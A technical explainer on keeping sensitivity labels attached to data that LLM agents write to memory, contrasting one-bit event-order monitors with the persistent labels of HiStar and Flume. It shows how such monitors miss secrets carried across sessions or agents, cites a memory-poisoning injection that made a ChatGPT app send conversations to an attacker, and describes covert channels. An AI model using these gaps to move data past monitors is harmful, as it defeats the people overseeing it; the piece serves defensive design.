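# Keeping sensitivity labels attached to data written to files, databases and agent memory

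## How a rule about the order of events misses a stored secret

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools that open files, query databases, run commands or send email. The model works from its context, the text available to it at that moment. One run of an agent is called a session. The program normally discards the context when a session ends, so the agent has to save anything it will need later. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of coding agents, describes systems that do this with an agent memory, a store of notes and past interactions that lasts between sessions.

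Some of those notes will contain confidential information. A common safeguard for agents is a rule about the order of events, such as "after reading a secret, send nothing outside". The rule works as long as the system recognises when the agent reads a secret. But once a payroll figure is saved in an ordinary note, opening that note looks like opening any other, so the rule isn't triggered.

The older alternative is to attach the restriction to the data, so that the restriction follows the data everywhere. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning gave it its standard mathematical form in 1976.

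### Labels, tags and joins

A sensitivity label shows which secrets a piece of data may contain, and so where the data may go. The simplest label is a set of tags, each for one kind of secret or one owner of secrets. A salary table might have the label {payroll}, a sick note {medical}, and a public price list the empty label {}.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result's label is the join (⊔) of their labels, which keeps every restriction of both. If labels are sets of tags, the join is their union, so a report that draws on salaries tagged "payroll" and sick notes tagged "medical" gets {payroll, medical}. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a policy monitor for agents that work in a command-line terminal, gives the general definition. Labels have an order ⊑, where A ⊑ B means that B is at least as restrictive as A, and the join is the least restrictive label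 that is at least as restrictive as both input labels. For sets of tags, ⊑ means "is a subset of".

A source is a call that brings labeled data in. A sink is a call through which data could leave or do harm, such as sending an email. Leaving out some special cases for copies and downloads, *Tether* tracks an agent with two updates:

- on reading r: label(context) becomes label(context) ⊔ label(r)
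- on writing r: label(r) becomes label(r) ⊔ label(context)

At a sink, the system checks that the outgoing data's label is ⊑ the label the destination may receive. A supplier's inbox may receive only data labeled {}, so {payroll} data may not go there unless someone authorized declassifies it, which means deliberately removing the tag.

The write update is crude. A note about the office coffee machine gets the tag {payroll} if the agent opened the salary table earlier in the session. A finer update would require separating the flows of information inside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, treats this as an open research problem because language models mix all their inputs.

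None of this helps on a later day unless the store saves the label with the data and restores it on every read. Such a label is called a persistent label. A few operating systems, databases and agent stores have persistent labels, but most rules commonly used for agents today don't use them.

### The rule and its one-bit monitor

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls. A monitor is a program that watches the trace and blocks a call that would break a rule, and an event-order rule is a rule over the sequence of calls. "After a secret read, no external send" is an event-order rule. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, it reads:

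G(read_secret → G ¬send_external)

G means "at this call and at every later one", so the formula requires that if a call reads a secret, neither that call nor any later one in the trace is an external send.

A monitor needs one bit of memory to enforce this rule. The bit starts at 0, and a secret read changes it to 1. The monitor allows an external send if the bit is 0 and blocks it if the bit is 1. No other call changes the bit. One bit is enough because which calls are allowed depends only on whether a secret read has occurred.

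The monitor keeps only one bit about the session, so it needs few resources and is easy to check. But that bit doesn't record which secret the agent read, or which file or note the agent put it in.

Rule languages for agents often present the order of events as if it were data flow. In *Dataflow Rules*, Invariant Labs' documentation for a guardrail product, the operator `->` matches any event that comes after another, however far apart they are. One example raises an error when a message containing an API key precedes a call that opens a pull request or adds a comment. The rule doesn't check whether the key is in the pull request. It uses the order of the two events to approximate the movement of data, which is reasonable as long as both events are in the same trace.

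### Monday's payroll file, Tuesday's email

In an invented example, a manager asks a company's agent on Monday how much the company can spend on packaging. The agent opens the payroll file, calculates the budget, and writes a note: "Payroll is 412,000 a month, so packaging can go up to 9,000." On Tuesday, in a new session, someone asks the agent to answer a packaging supplier's question about the budget. The agent finds the note and emails both figures to the supplier.

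| Event | Kind of call | Monitor's decision | Bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's session starts | – | – | 0 |
| Read the payroll file | secret read | allow | 1 |
| Write the note | neither | allow | 1 |
| Monday's session ends | – | – | gone |
| Tuesday's session starts | – | – | 0 |
| Read the note | neither | allow | 0 |
| Email the supplier | external send | allow | 0 |

The monitor applied the rule correctly on both days. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026), a paper on runtime monitoring in general, uses the usual definition of a policy as a set of traces. A trace satisfies the policy if it is in the set and violates it otherwise. Monday's trace has a secret read but no send, and Tuesday's has a send but no secret read, so both are in the set. Only the two traces combined violate the policy, and no monitor ever received the combined trace.

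Within one trace, writing a secret to a file does not get it past the monitor. If the agent had tried to email the supplier on Monday afternoon, after writing the note, the bit would still have been 1 and the monitor would have blocked the email. Passing the figure through ten files and a database first would have made no difference, because no write or ordinary read resets the bit to 0.

Sistla and colleagues have an example that seems to point the other way. An agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential server inventory over that report, and runs the identical upload command again. The first upload should pass and the second should fail. They argue that monitors built on event histories keep no persistent labels on files, so that whoever writes the policy has to reconstruct each flow over a fixed number of copies. That is a fair criticism of a rule which tries to follow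 one particular file. The one-bit rule gets the example right anyway, provided the monitor counts the copy as a secret read. What it gets wrong is the aftermath: it also blocks every later upload of a public file, which *Tether* allows. So inside one session, doing without labels costs precision and does not by itself leak anything. (If a script opens the inventory and the monitor has no record of that, the bit never goes to 1 at all. But that is a failure to observe the source, and labels are just as exposed to it.)

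The secret leaks when the bit fails to carry over. This happens most obviously when a new session starts, but it can happen in other ways too.

The rule can also miss a secret when one agent writes the note and a colleague's agent reads it, even in the same minute, because each agent has its own trace and its own bit. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that a linear history of messages cannot capture how information flows across a group of agents, so its system records a graph of which events depended on which.

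A rule can also reset while the secret is still stored. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for checking the recorded behaviour of agents, has a rule form in which a trigger forbids some event until a resolving event occurs. If the resolving event is a manager's approval, approving one email returns the bit to 0 and lifts the ban, even though the payroll figure is still in the note.

### How far one real trace reaches

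Whether this matters in practice depends on where products start and end a trace. Dogwood, a rule language for agent tool calls from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a well-documented example. InfoQ (2026) covered its open-source release in August 2026. AWS uses Dogwood in Bedrock AgentCore, a service that places a gateway between agents and their tools.

Dogwood can express the payroll rule almost word for word. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* lists "Deny external API calls after sensitive data was accessed in this session" among the rules customers can enforce. In its hospital example, the gateway refuses the agent's call to an outside notification service once the agent has read a patient's chart. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, such a rule is written as a `forbid` on the sending tool, with the condition `formerly within` some period on the reading tool.

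The trace does not span sessions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition considers only events from the same session as the current request, and a new session starts with an empty history. The customer's application chooses the session ID, and AWS recommends a fresh one for each conversation, which puts Monday's read and Tuesday's email in different traces. AWS warns that a caller can reset a rate-limit count by starting a new session, but in the payroll case the history resets without anyone intending it.

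Giving each user one permanent ID, which AWS lists as an option for things like daily budgets, would not fully solve the problem because a condition can look back at most 24 hours. If the agent reads the payroll file at nine on Monday and sends an email at ten on Tuesday, the read falls outside that period. The session also expires after 24 hours without activity, and adding or updating any temporal policy ends all open sessions. A second agent inherits the session if AWS's own components call it in the middle of a task, but not if it connects under a different identity, even with the same ID, because the gateway keeps authenticated callers separate.

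Other designs set similar boundaries. Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* defines a trace as the events of one multi-turn interaction. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine from Google, a language model writes a new policy for each request, and each policy governs a single task.

### Two repairs that need no labels

Keeping one bit per agent and never clearing it would stop Tuesday's email, but it would also permanently block every other email to anyone outside once the agent had read a secret. If one session in twenty touches something secret, the chance that the bit is still 0 after sixty sessions is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. Every agent that uses the same store would also have to share the bit, since a colleague's agent can read the same notes. If one agent then read the payroll file, none of them could email anyone outside. Sooner or later someone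 would clear the bit so that people could get on with their work, and the note containing the secret would still be in the store.

The other repair is to treat every read from the store as a read of secret data. The bit can reset to 0 each morning, but on Tuesday it changes to 1 as soon as the agent opens the note, so the monitor blocks the email. Nothing leaks through the store, and no one has to label anything.

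The cost is easy to count. Imagine a store of 200 notes, 10 of them derived from secrets. An agent that opens one note and then tries to send an email hits the block whichever note it was. For 190 of the 200 notes, or 95%, the block protects nothing. Agents usually read more than one note, though, and that changes the picture. If a session picks its notes at random:

| Notes the session reads | Chance that at least one derives from a secret | Chance that the block protects nothing |
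|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 20 | 66% | 34% |

Under this repair, the monitor blocks the email in every one of these sessions. With correct persistent labels, it would block only the share in the middle column. Labels therefore help a lot when an agent reads one or two notes, and much less when it reads many. Real agents don't pick notes at random, and one that answers a supplier will mostly open notes about suppliers, so the true figures could be higher or lower than these. The figures in the middle column also grow over time as agents write new notes in sessions where they have already read labeled ones, a problem known as label creep.

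The repair also requires every store read to appear in the trace. *Kairos* (2026), another monitor for agents, treats the agent's temporary files as part of the agent and does not mediate them. Jha and colleagues place agent memory in the part of the system that assembles the context before the model runs. If the surrounding program inserts the notes into the context itself, there may be no tool call for the monitor to act on. Counting that step as a secret read would start every session with the bit at 1, and the agent could never send anything outside.

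One compromise is to put the ten sensitive notes in their own folder and treat only reads from that folder as secret reads. This works well, but the folder is itself a label, recorded as a location, and someone has to assign it correctly when writing each note. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) also argues, without an experiment, that labels are needed, because leakage between sessions becomes "an emergent default" without mandatory labels on what agents write to memory and retrieve from it.

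### Secrecy labels and integrity labels

The labels described so far record how secret data is, while an integrity label records how far the data can be trusted. Policies often use both, and *Tether* pairs them in one label, but secrecy and integrity are independent. The payroll file is secret and trustworthy, whereas a stranger's web page is public and an agent should trust nothing in it.

Event-order rules of both kinds look the same when written down. One rule from Invariant Labs forbids the agent to send an email after it has looked at a suspicious message in its inbox. The rule needs the same one-bit monitor as the payroll rule, but here the bit means "has read something that may be hostile", and the danger is that the agent obeys what it read.

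The distinction matters for reading the evidence because most experiments on agents test integrity. Tiffany and colleagues assume an attacker has fully taken over the agent and test whether the policy still allows any of the attacker's goals. Their policies rule out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, two collections of test tasks for agents. These results don't show whether such a policy would protect the payroll note, because nobody hijacked the agent on Tuesday. The user asked for an email to the supplier, and a policy written from that request would presumably permit one.

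Attacks on stored memory show the same difference between integrity and sensitivity labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a hostile document or web page planted instructions in the app's saved memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. An integrity label recording that the memory entry came from outside could have stopped the app from acting on it. A sensitivity label on the same entry would have been empty, because the attacker's instructions weren't secret. The payroll note has a clean integrity label, so only a sensitivity label would have kept its figures from the supplier.

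## HiStar: a label on every object, kept on disk

HiStar is a research operating system that puts a label on everything a program can read or write, and saves the labels on disk with the data. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) describes the system. Its designers had in mind programs that deliberately try to leak what they read, a harder case than the unintentional leak in the payroll example.

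### Six kinds of object

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to reach memory, the disk or the network. HiStar's kernel has six kinds of object, and every object has a label:

- a segment is a string of bytes, used as a file or as a piece of memory
- a container holds other objects, as a directory does
- a thread is a running sequence of instructions
- an address space lists the segments that a thread can use as memory
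- a gate is an entry point through which a thread can jump into another program's code and gain privileges there
- a device is a piece of hardware such as a network card

A library with no special privileges builds files, processes and user accounts out of the kernel's six kinds of object (a file is a segment, a directory is a container). The kernel holds the labels and compares them whenever a thread tries to read or write, so a bug in the file system can't strip a label off a file. The 2006 kernel has about 15,200 lines of C and is the only code in the system that everyone fully trusts.

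### Levels, ownership and clearance

In the simple labels described earlier, a tag is either present or absent. HiStar took its labels from Asbestos, an older research system that Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues describe in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*. In these labels every tag (a "category" in HiStar's vocabulary) has a level:

| Level | Effect on an object that has the tag at this level |
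|---|---|
| 0 | threads can't write to it by default |
| 1 | no restriction |
| 2 | threads can read it by default, but can't then export or declassify the data |
| 3 | threads can't read it by default |
| ⋆ | ownership of the tag; only threads and gates can have this level |

A private file usually has the label {r 3, w 0, 1}, which puts the tag r at level 3, the tag w at level 0 and every other tag at level 1. The tag r keeps the contents secret, and w protects them from changes, so one label covers both secrecy and integrity.

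Any thread can create a new tag. It then owns the tag, at level ⋆, and can share ownership with other threads. An owner can declassify data in that tag, but owning it gives no special rights over other tags. Unlike ordinary Unix systems, HiStar has no all-powerful superuser account, so no account owns every tag.

Each thread also has a clearance, a second label that limits how far the thread may raise its own. A thread normally starts with the label {1} and the clearance {2}. It can raise itself to level 2 in any tag, which lets it read level-2 data, but it can't reach level 3 unless an owner gives it more clearance. (In a later version of the paper, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues (2011) replaced the levels with plain sets of tags. The account here keeps to the 2006 design.)

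### The rules for reading and writing

Labels are compared tag by tag. Information can flow from label L₁ to label L₂, written L₁ ⊑ L₂, if L₁(c) ≤ L₂(c) for every tag c. The join takes the higher level in each tag:

(L₁ ⊔ L₂)(c) = max(L₁(c), L₂(c))

Ownership complicates the comparison. When an owner reads, ⋆ has to count as higher than every number, so that the owner can read anything in that tag. When it writes, ⋆ has to count as lower than every number, so that the data can go anywhere. Zeldovich and colleagues use a second symbol, ✪, for the high reading, which gives the order ⋆ < 0 < 1 < 2 < 3 < ✪. Let high(L) be the label L with each ⋆ changed to ✪, and low(L) the label with each ✪ changed back to ⋆. For a thread T and an object O, the rules are:

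- T may read O only if L(O) ⊑ high(L(T))
- T may write to O only if L(T) ⊑ L(O) and L(O) ⊑ high(L(T))

The write rule includes the read rule because a thread almost always learns something when it writes to an object, even if only whether the write succeeded.

A thread that isn't allowed to read an object can ask the kernel to raise its label. The lowest label that will do is

L′(T) = low(high(L(T)) ⊔ L(O))

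Suppose a thread has the label {a ⋆, 1}, so it owns the tag a, and it tries to read a payroll file labeled {a 3, p 2, 1}.

1. high(L(T)) is {a ✪, 1}.
2. The join with the file's label is {a ✪, p 2, 1}.
3. Changing ✪ back gives {a ⋆, p 2, 1}.

The thread keeps its ownership of a, and its level in p rises from 1 to 2, which the default clearance allows. If the file had been at level 3 in p, the thread would have needed level 3 too, and the kernel would have refused.

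Once the thread is at p 2, it can't write to anything that has p at level 1, which includes ordinary notes and the network. It also can't lower its level again, because a new label must be ⊒ the old one, and only an owner of p can bypass this rule. The one-bit monitor works much the same way within a session, except that HiStar keeps a separate level for each tag.

### A hostile virus scanner

The paper's main example is ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. The scanner must read all of a user's files, and a separate background program, the update daemon, must use the network to fetch descriptions of new viruses. Suppose an attacker controls both programs and wants the files of a user called Bob.

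On Linux, the scanner can read Bob's tax return and write a copy to /tmp, a directory that all programs share for temporary files. The update daemon opens the copy and sends it out, hidden in the contents, order or timing of its update requests. Linux checks that the scanner may read Bob's files, that it may create a file in /tmp, and that the daemon may open that file, and all three checks pass. Linux has no record that the copy came from a private file, so it treats the daemon's read like any other.

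An administrator could give the scanner its own user account and confine it to one part of the file system. But that requires highly privileged setup code and may break the helper programs the scanner needs to unpack files. It also leaves other channels open, such as network sockets.

On HiStar, Bob's files have the label {br 3, bw 0, 1}, where br and bw are his read and write tags. Bob starts the scanner through `wrap`, a program of 110 lines. `wrap` creates a new tag v, sets up a private temporary directory, and runs the scanner at level 3 in v. The labels are then:

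| Component | Label |
|---|---|
| Bob's files | {br 3, bw 0, 1} |
| `wrap` | {br ⋆, v ⋆, 1} |
| Scanner and its helpers | {br ⋆, v 3, 1} |
| Private temporary directory | {br 3, v 3, 1} |
| Update daemon and network | {1} |

If the attacker tries the same trick here, the rules give these results:

| Attempt | Deciding comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner reads the tax return | br: 3 ≤ ✪ | allowed |
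| Scanner writes to a shared directory labeled {1} | v: 3 ≤ 1 is false | refused |
| Scanner creates a copy labeled {v 3, 1} in the private directory | v: 3 ≤ 3 | allowed |
| Daemon reads the copy | v: 3 ≤ 1 is false | refused |
| Daemon raises itself to v 3 | v: 3 ≤ 2, its clearance, is false | refused |

The scanner owns br because it needs Bob's permission to read his files, so it can leave br off the copy. It has to keep v, because a thread may create an object only with a label between its own label and its clearance, L(T) ⊑ L(O) ⊑ C(T), and so anything the scanner creates has v at level 3. The tag v therefore stops the leak, even though Bob's tag br was on the data from the start.

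If `wrap` had used level 2 instead, the daemon could have raised its own label and read the copy, but it could not then have written to the network.

Only `wrap` owns v, so the scanner's results can reach Bob's screen only through `wrap`. In general, the kernel lets one object affect a less restricted one only if an owner of each tag responsible for the difference takes part. To be confident that the scanner can't leak Bob's files, except through the covert channels discussed below, a reviewer has to check only the kernel and the 110 lines of `wrap`, not ClamAV.

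`wrap` controls where the results go but can't determine what they contain. Zeldovich and colleagues point out that even one bit, such as whether any of Bob's files is infected, would be hard to publish safely. A hostile scanner could use that bit to encode any fact about Bob's data.

### What comes back after a restart

HiStar has a single-level store, in which all objects belong to one store whether or not they are currently in memory. The kernel saves snapshots of the whole system to disk and restores the latest one when the machine starts. Running programs therefore survive a restart along with files, whereas in an ordinary operating system a restart clears the programs from memory. Since a file is a segment and every segment has a label, the kernel needs no extra mechanism to save labels to disk.

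HiStar also restores threads, with their labels, after a restart. If the power fails while the scanner is at v 3, it is still at v 3 when the machine restarts. The one-bit monitor, by contrast, loses its bit when a session ends. The single-level store also removes the need for trusted start-up scripts that relaunch each background program with the right privileges.

On HiStar, the payroll example would go differently. Suppose the payroll file has the label {p 2, 1} and each session of the agent runs as a new thread. On Monday the agent raises itself to p 2 to read the file, so the note it creates must have p at level 2 or higher. On Tuesday a new thread starts at {1} and can't read the note until it raises itself to p 2, after which it can't email the supplier. The restriction comes from the note's label, so it applies even though Tuesday's thread has no record of Monday's session.

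HiStar tracks a whole thread at a time, though, so any harmless note the agent wrote later on Monday would also get p 2.

### Why a file's label never changes

Every HiStar object except a thread keeps the label it got when a thread created it, because a label can itself carry information. If the scanner could raise the label on a file that the update daemon normally reads, it could send a 1 by raising the label or a 0 by leaving it alone. The daemon would learn the bit by trying to open the file.

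To prevent this, HiStar protects an object's label with the label of the container that holds the object. The object's own label can't do this, because a thread that is refused access to the object learns something about the label from the refusal. A thread that can read a directory can see the labels of the files in it and work out how far it would have to raise its own label to read one. But an object can be in several containers with different labels, and Zeldovich and colleagues give this as the reason for fixing an object's label when it is created.

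Fixed labels also let the kernel cache the result of comparing two labels, because that result will never change.

*Tether*, the monitor for command-line agents, instead raises a file's label when an agent writes to it. In principle, a hostile program could use those label changes to send bits. This could matter if an attacker controls the agent, but hardly matters for accidental leaks, such as an agent revealing a payroll figure.

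To put data under a different label on HiStar, a thread makes a copy, which the kernel can do efficiently for some kinds of object. The copy is a new object, so the creation rule applies, and a thread can give it a lower level in a tag only if the thread owns that tag. HiStar's versions of the Unix commands that change a file's permissions or owner copy the file in this way and cut off any program that has the old one open. If the payroll department wanted to publish its monthly total, an owner of p would create a new file without the restriction, and the original would keep its label. If someone saves a secret under too weak a label, making a stricter copy leaves the original in place, and someone has to find and delete it.

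Threads are the exception because they need to read different things at different times. Even so, HiStar never raises a thread's label automatically. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, in *Nickel*, a framework for proving such systems correct, show how automatic raising leaks information:

1. An unrestricted thread starts an unrestricted helper.
2. A thread that has read a secret sends the helper a message to signal 1, or does nothing to signal 0.
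3. If a message arrives, the system automatically raises the helper's label.
4. The helper sends a message to the unrestricted thread only if its own label is still low.

The unrestricted thread gets the bit from whether a message arrives, and its own label never changes. On HiStar, the helper's label goes up only when the helper requests it, so the thread with the secret can't use that label as a signal.

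### Speed

Zeldovich and colleagues compared HiStar with Linux on identical machines, each with a 2.4 GHz processor and a 40 GB hard disk. The small-file tests used 10,000 files of 1 kB each, and the large-file tests used one 100 MB file.

| Test | HiStar (seconds) | Linux (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Create small files, without waiting for the disk | 0.31 | 0.316 |
| Create small files, saving each to disk | 459 | 558 |
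| Create small files, one snapshot at the end | 2.57 | – |
| Read small files from disk | 6.49 | 1.86 |
| Read small files, with the disk's read-ahead off | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Delete small files, saving each deletion | 456 | 173 |
| Delete small files, one snapshot at the end | 0.38 | – |
| Write the large file in order | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Write to random places in the large file, saving each write | 93.0 | 89.7 |
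| Read the large file from disk | 1.96 | 1.80 |

HiStar was much slower in two of these tests, and the paper attributes neither result to labels. Linux read files faster because it stores files from the same directory close together, so the disk often reads the next file before Linux requests it. With this read-ahead turned off, the two systems were equally fast. Deletion was slower on HiStar because it saves a change to a directory by taking a snapshot of the entire system, whereas Linux writes only the changed entry.

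A program that creates thousands of files can also save time by taking one snapshot at the end, which was about 200 times faster than saving each file separately on Linux. If the machine crashes before the snapshot, the store looks as if the program had never started.

Scanning a 100 MB file for viruses took 18.7 seconds on both HiStar and Linux, and `wrap` added no measurable time. HiStar was most clearly slower at starting programs by the standard Unix method, which took 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 0.18 on Linux.

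These tests compare whole operating systems, so they don't isolate how much time label checks take, but they suggest that labels needn't make a file system slow. HiStar's code for comparing very large labels had not been optimized, so a store whose notes have hundreds of tags each might perform differently.

### Leaks, quotas and programs that won't die

HiStar can still leak data through covert channels, which carry information through something that nobody designed for communication. The scanner could keep the processor busy to send a 1 and idle to send a 0, and an unrestricted program could detect the slowdown in its own work. If that program answers requests over the network, someone outside could measure the delays. Zeldovich and colleagues say they don't know how to solve this. They can only limit the damage, by having `wrap` kill the scanner after a while and by using the clearance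 rule to stop most programs from reading level-3 data.

A program could also leak a bit to another program by either filling the disk or leaving some room, because the other can try to save something and see whether it fits. HiStar therefore gives every object a quota, and a container's quota has to cover everything inside it. The 2006 version had no quotas for processor time, and its library did not yet manage disk quotas automatically by default. The root container, which holds everything else, has an unlimited quota, which Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues identify as a potential covert channel.

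Deletion can also leak information in HiStar. A thread can delete an object if it can write to the object's container, even if it can't write to the object itself. It can therefore send a bit by deleting the object or leaving it, and a thread that is supposed to receive nothing from it may be able to see the result. Zeldovich and colleagues knew about this leak and allowed it only where the object's creator owned the relevant tags. They considered it small and approved in advance by the creator.

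NiStar, a kernel that Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues modelled on HiStar, closes the channel by also requiring permission to write to the object. However, this requirement lets users create "zombie" objects that nobody in the system can delete, as the same group explain in *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019).

Restarting a computer normally gets rid of a program that has gone wrong, but HiStar's single-level store brings the program back with everything else. An administrator can remove it by deleting its container, even without permission to read the program's data, because the right to delete from the root container is separate from the right to read what is there. If a program crashes while changing a directory, the directory can stay locked. The 2006 version of HiStar could not recover from this, and it had no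 system-wide backup and restore.

All of this depends on the kernel making every check correctly. According to Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, two bug-finding tools, KLEE and STACK, found missing or incorrect checks in HiStar's kernel. NiStar has a machine-checked proof that neither its design nor its code allows a forbidden flow, but the proof doesn't cover physical timing or computers that run several threads at once.

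The Stanford Secure Computer Systems group offers HiStar's source code and a CD image that boots it to a Unix command line. But anyone who wants to use HiStar's labels has to replace their operating system. Flume avoids this by running on top of Linux.

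## Flume: labels on files in an ordinary operating system

Flume labels running programs and files on an ordinary Linux machine, so users can keep their operating system and most of their software. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes the system.

Flume's main component is a monitor, an ordinary program that records the label of every process (a running program). A small module in the Linux kernel stops confined processes from opening files directly. Instead, a confined process has to send a request to the monitor, which compares the labels, opens the file and passes back the open file. A replacement for the standard C library makes these requests automatically, so much existing software needs little change. Programs that use the standard Unix call `fork` to start other programs do need changes, because confined processes can't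 use it. Unconfined processes still run under Linux's usual permissions.

### Tags, and the right to remove them

In Flume, each process p has a sensitivity label S(p) and an integrity label I(p). Both are sets of tags, without levels like HiStar's. A tag in S(p) means that p may have read the kind of secret the tag represents. A tag in I(p) means that someone entitled to do so has vouched for everything p has read.

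Two rights, called capabilities, go with each tag t. The capability t+ lets a process add t to its labels, and t− lets a process remove it. Any process can create a tag and then owns both capabilities. It can pass them on to other processes, and when it creates the tag it can also give one of them to every process on the machine. This choice produces three policies:

| Policy | Who can add the tag | Who can remove it |
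|---|---|---|
| Export protection | anyone | only the owner |
| Read protection | only the owner | only the owner |
| Integrity protection | only the owner | anyone |

("The owner" here includes any process that has received the capability from the owner.)

Export protection fits the payroll example best. An agent could add the payroll tag, read the file and calculate a packaging budget, but it couldn't then email anyone outside. Read protection would prevent the agent from reading the file at all. Read protection is also the better defence against covert channels, because the process never has the data to leak.

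A process can change its label only if it owns t+ for every tag it adds and t− for every tag it removes. Let D(p) be the set of tags for which p owns both capabilities. Then p can send data to q if

S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q)

If neither process owns both capabilities for any tag, this is the ordinary rule S(p) ⊆ S(q). The extra terms cover a process that could remove a tag, send its message and add the tag again. Flume lets it send the message without removing the tag first. The integrity rule works in the opposite direction. It requires I(q) − D(q) ⊆ I(p) ∪ D(p), so q can't receive data less trustworthy than its own label indicates.

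If Flume applied the first rule to every message, a process with both capabilities could declassify data by accident. Flume therefore gives each open file and connection its own label, which by default equals the process's label. The process must explicitly change a connection's label to declassify data through it.

Krohn and colleagues use a shared calendar to show how this works for data from two people. Alice's calendar has the label {a} and Bob's has {b}. Bob runs a program that reads both, so its label is {a, b}. He gives it b− but not a−. The program finds times when both are free, removes b from its label, and saves the times in a file labeled {a}. Alice can export that file. Bob can't, although his own program wrote it, because the file still contains information about Alice's calendar.

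### Bob's text editor

Suppose Bob has downloaded a text editor that secretly posts his files to a public website. He has a tag b with export protection, and his secret file has the label {b}.

1. Bob's shell, the program in which he types commands, has an empty label and owns b−. It needs b− because his terminal counts as part of the outside world.
2. The shell starts the editor with the label {b} and without b−. Two pipes, which carry data between processes, connect the editor to the shell.
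3. The editor opens the secret file. The file's label {b} is a subset of the editor's label {b}, so the monitor allows it.
4. The editor tries to write the text to a public file in /tmp. The public file's label is {}, and {b} ⊆ {} is false, so the monitor refuses.
5. The editor tries to remove b from its label. It doesn't own b−, so the monitor refuses.
6. The editor tries to send the text to the website. Flume treats the network as a process with a permanently empty label, so the comparison is again {b} ⊆ {}, and the write fails.
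7. The editor sends the text to the shell through a pipe, and the shell displays it on Bob's terminal.

Opening the network connection first wouldn't help the editor, because a process with an outside connection must be able to remove every tag in its label. The editor can't remove b, so it couldn't add b while connected.

The editor can still save a copy of the secret text, as long as the copy has b in its label. Any confined program that later opens the copy, whatever the file is called, must first add b to its own label and then can't reach the network either. Bob needs to trust the shell and Flume, but he doesn't need to read the editor's code.

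### Where Flume keeps a file's label

Flume treats a file as a process whose labels never change. The process that creates a file chooses its labels, but those labels must allow the process to write to the file. A process labeled {b} can therefore leave b off a new file only if it owns b−.

Flume stores each file as an ordinary file in an ordinary Linux file system and keeps its label in the file's extended attributes, a small area for extra information about the file. A long label may not fit there, so a separate program, the tag registry, gives long labels short permanent nicknames. An administrator can assign one label to everything in a read-only directory such as /usr, which contains installed software.

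Linux's software for the NFS file-sharing protocol didn't support extended attributes at the time, so for files shared over a network, Flume stored a 60-bit nickname in the two fields that normally record a file's user and group. Each field held 30 bits, as a number between 2³⁰ and 2³¹, to avoid the numbers of real users and groups. However, the file server had to run with full administrator rights to change those fields.

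The monitor compares labels only when a process opens a file. After that, the process reads and writes through Linux directly. This is safe because the labels on the file and on the process's connection to it are both fixed. But an open file can prevent a process from changing its own label. In slides from their conference talk, Krohn and colleagues show a process that opens a public file for writing and then tries to add the tag HR. Flume blocks this because the process could otherwise write HR secrets into the public file. In the slides, the process can add the tag once it closes the file. The implementation in the paper was stricter. The monitor couldn't verify that a process had closed a file, so it counted the file as open until the process exited.

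In the payroll example, Flume gives the same protection as HiStar. It is just as imprecise, because it labels whole processes. *Laminar*, a paper on a system that also labels individual objects in a program's memory, criticises operating-system labels as inefficient at following data inside a program.

### File names can reveal secrets too

A program that has read a secret could reveal it by creating an empty file called "merger-approved". Flume therefore protects a file's name and label with the directory's label, much as HiStar does with its containers. The file's own label protects its contents and details such as its length.

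Directories usually become more secret further down the tree. The top directory has an empty sensitivity label, so anyone can list it. A public directory can hold secret files as long as their names aren't secret. But a process labeled {payroll} can't create a file in a public directory, even if the file would have the right label.

Krohn and colleagues offer two solutions. A process can create empty files with restrictive labels before it reads anything secret, then add the tag, read the secret and fill in the files. Or it can use a special directory called /ihome, which has a subdirectory for each combination of labels. Each subdirectory's name is a written form of its labels, so it reveals nothing else. A process can pass through /ihome to reach a file but can't list the contents of /ihome.

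Both are awkward for an agent's notes. To create a note in advance, the agent has to predict, before opening the payroll file, that it will need one. With /ihome, Monday's agent can save a note at any time, but Tuesday's agent can't see the note's name until it adds "payroll" to its label. To look through all its notes, an agent would have to decide at the start which tags to accept, and it would keep those tags even if it found nothing useful.

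### How the right to declassify survives a restart

Flume has to save capabilities as well as the labels on disk, because processes lose their capabilities when they exit. Otherwise, if the only process that owned b− stopped, nobody could ever remove the tag b from Bob's files. HiStar avoids this problem by restoring its running programs after a restart, which Linux doesn't do.

The tag registry does this with login tokens. A process that owns a capability can have the registry create a token, a long random string, and store it in a database with the capability. Any process that presents the token gets the capability, even after a restart or on another machine that uses the same registry. Tokens can expire, which is useful for a website that keeps one in a visitor's browser for a single visit.

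A token works like a password, so a program that stole Bob's token for b− could export all his files. To keep tokens away from ordinary programs, Flume has "setlabel" files, each containing a token and a command. No process can read these files, but a process with suitable labels can ask the monitor to run the command in a new process, which starts with the token's capability. The file can also set a minimum integrity label for whoever runs it and a maximum sensitivity label, which limits the kinds of secrets the command can declassify.

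For an agent store, this would separate the agent from the right to declassify. The agent could, for instance, run a small program that publishes the monthly payroll total, but couldn't use the program's capability for anything else. Someone would still have to check that the program publishes only the total.

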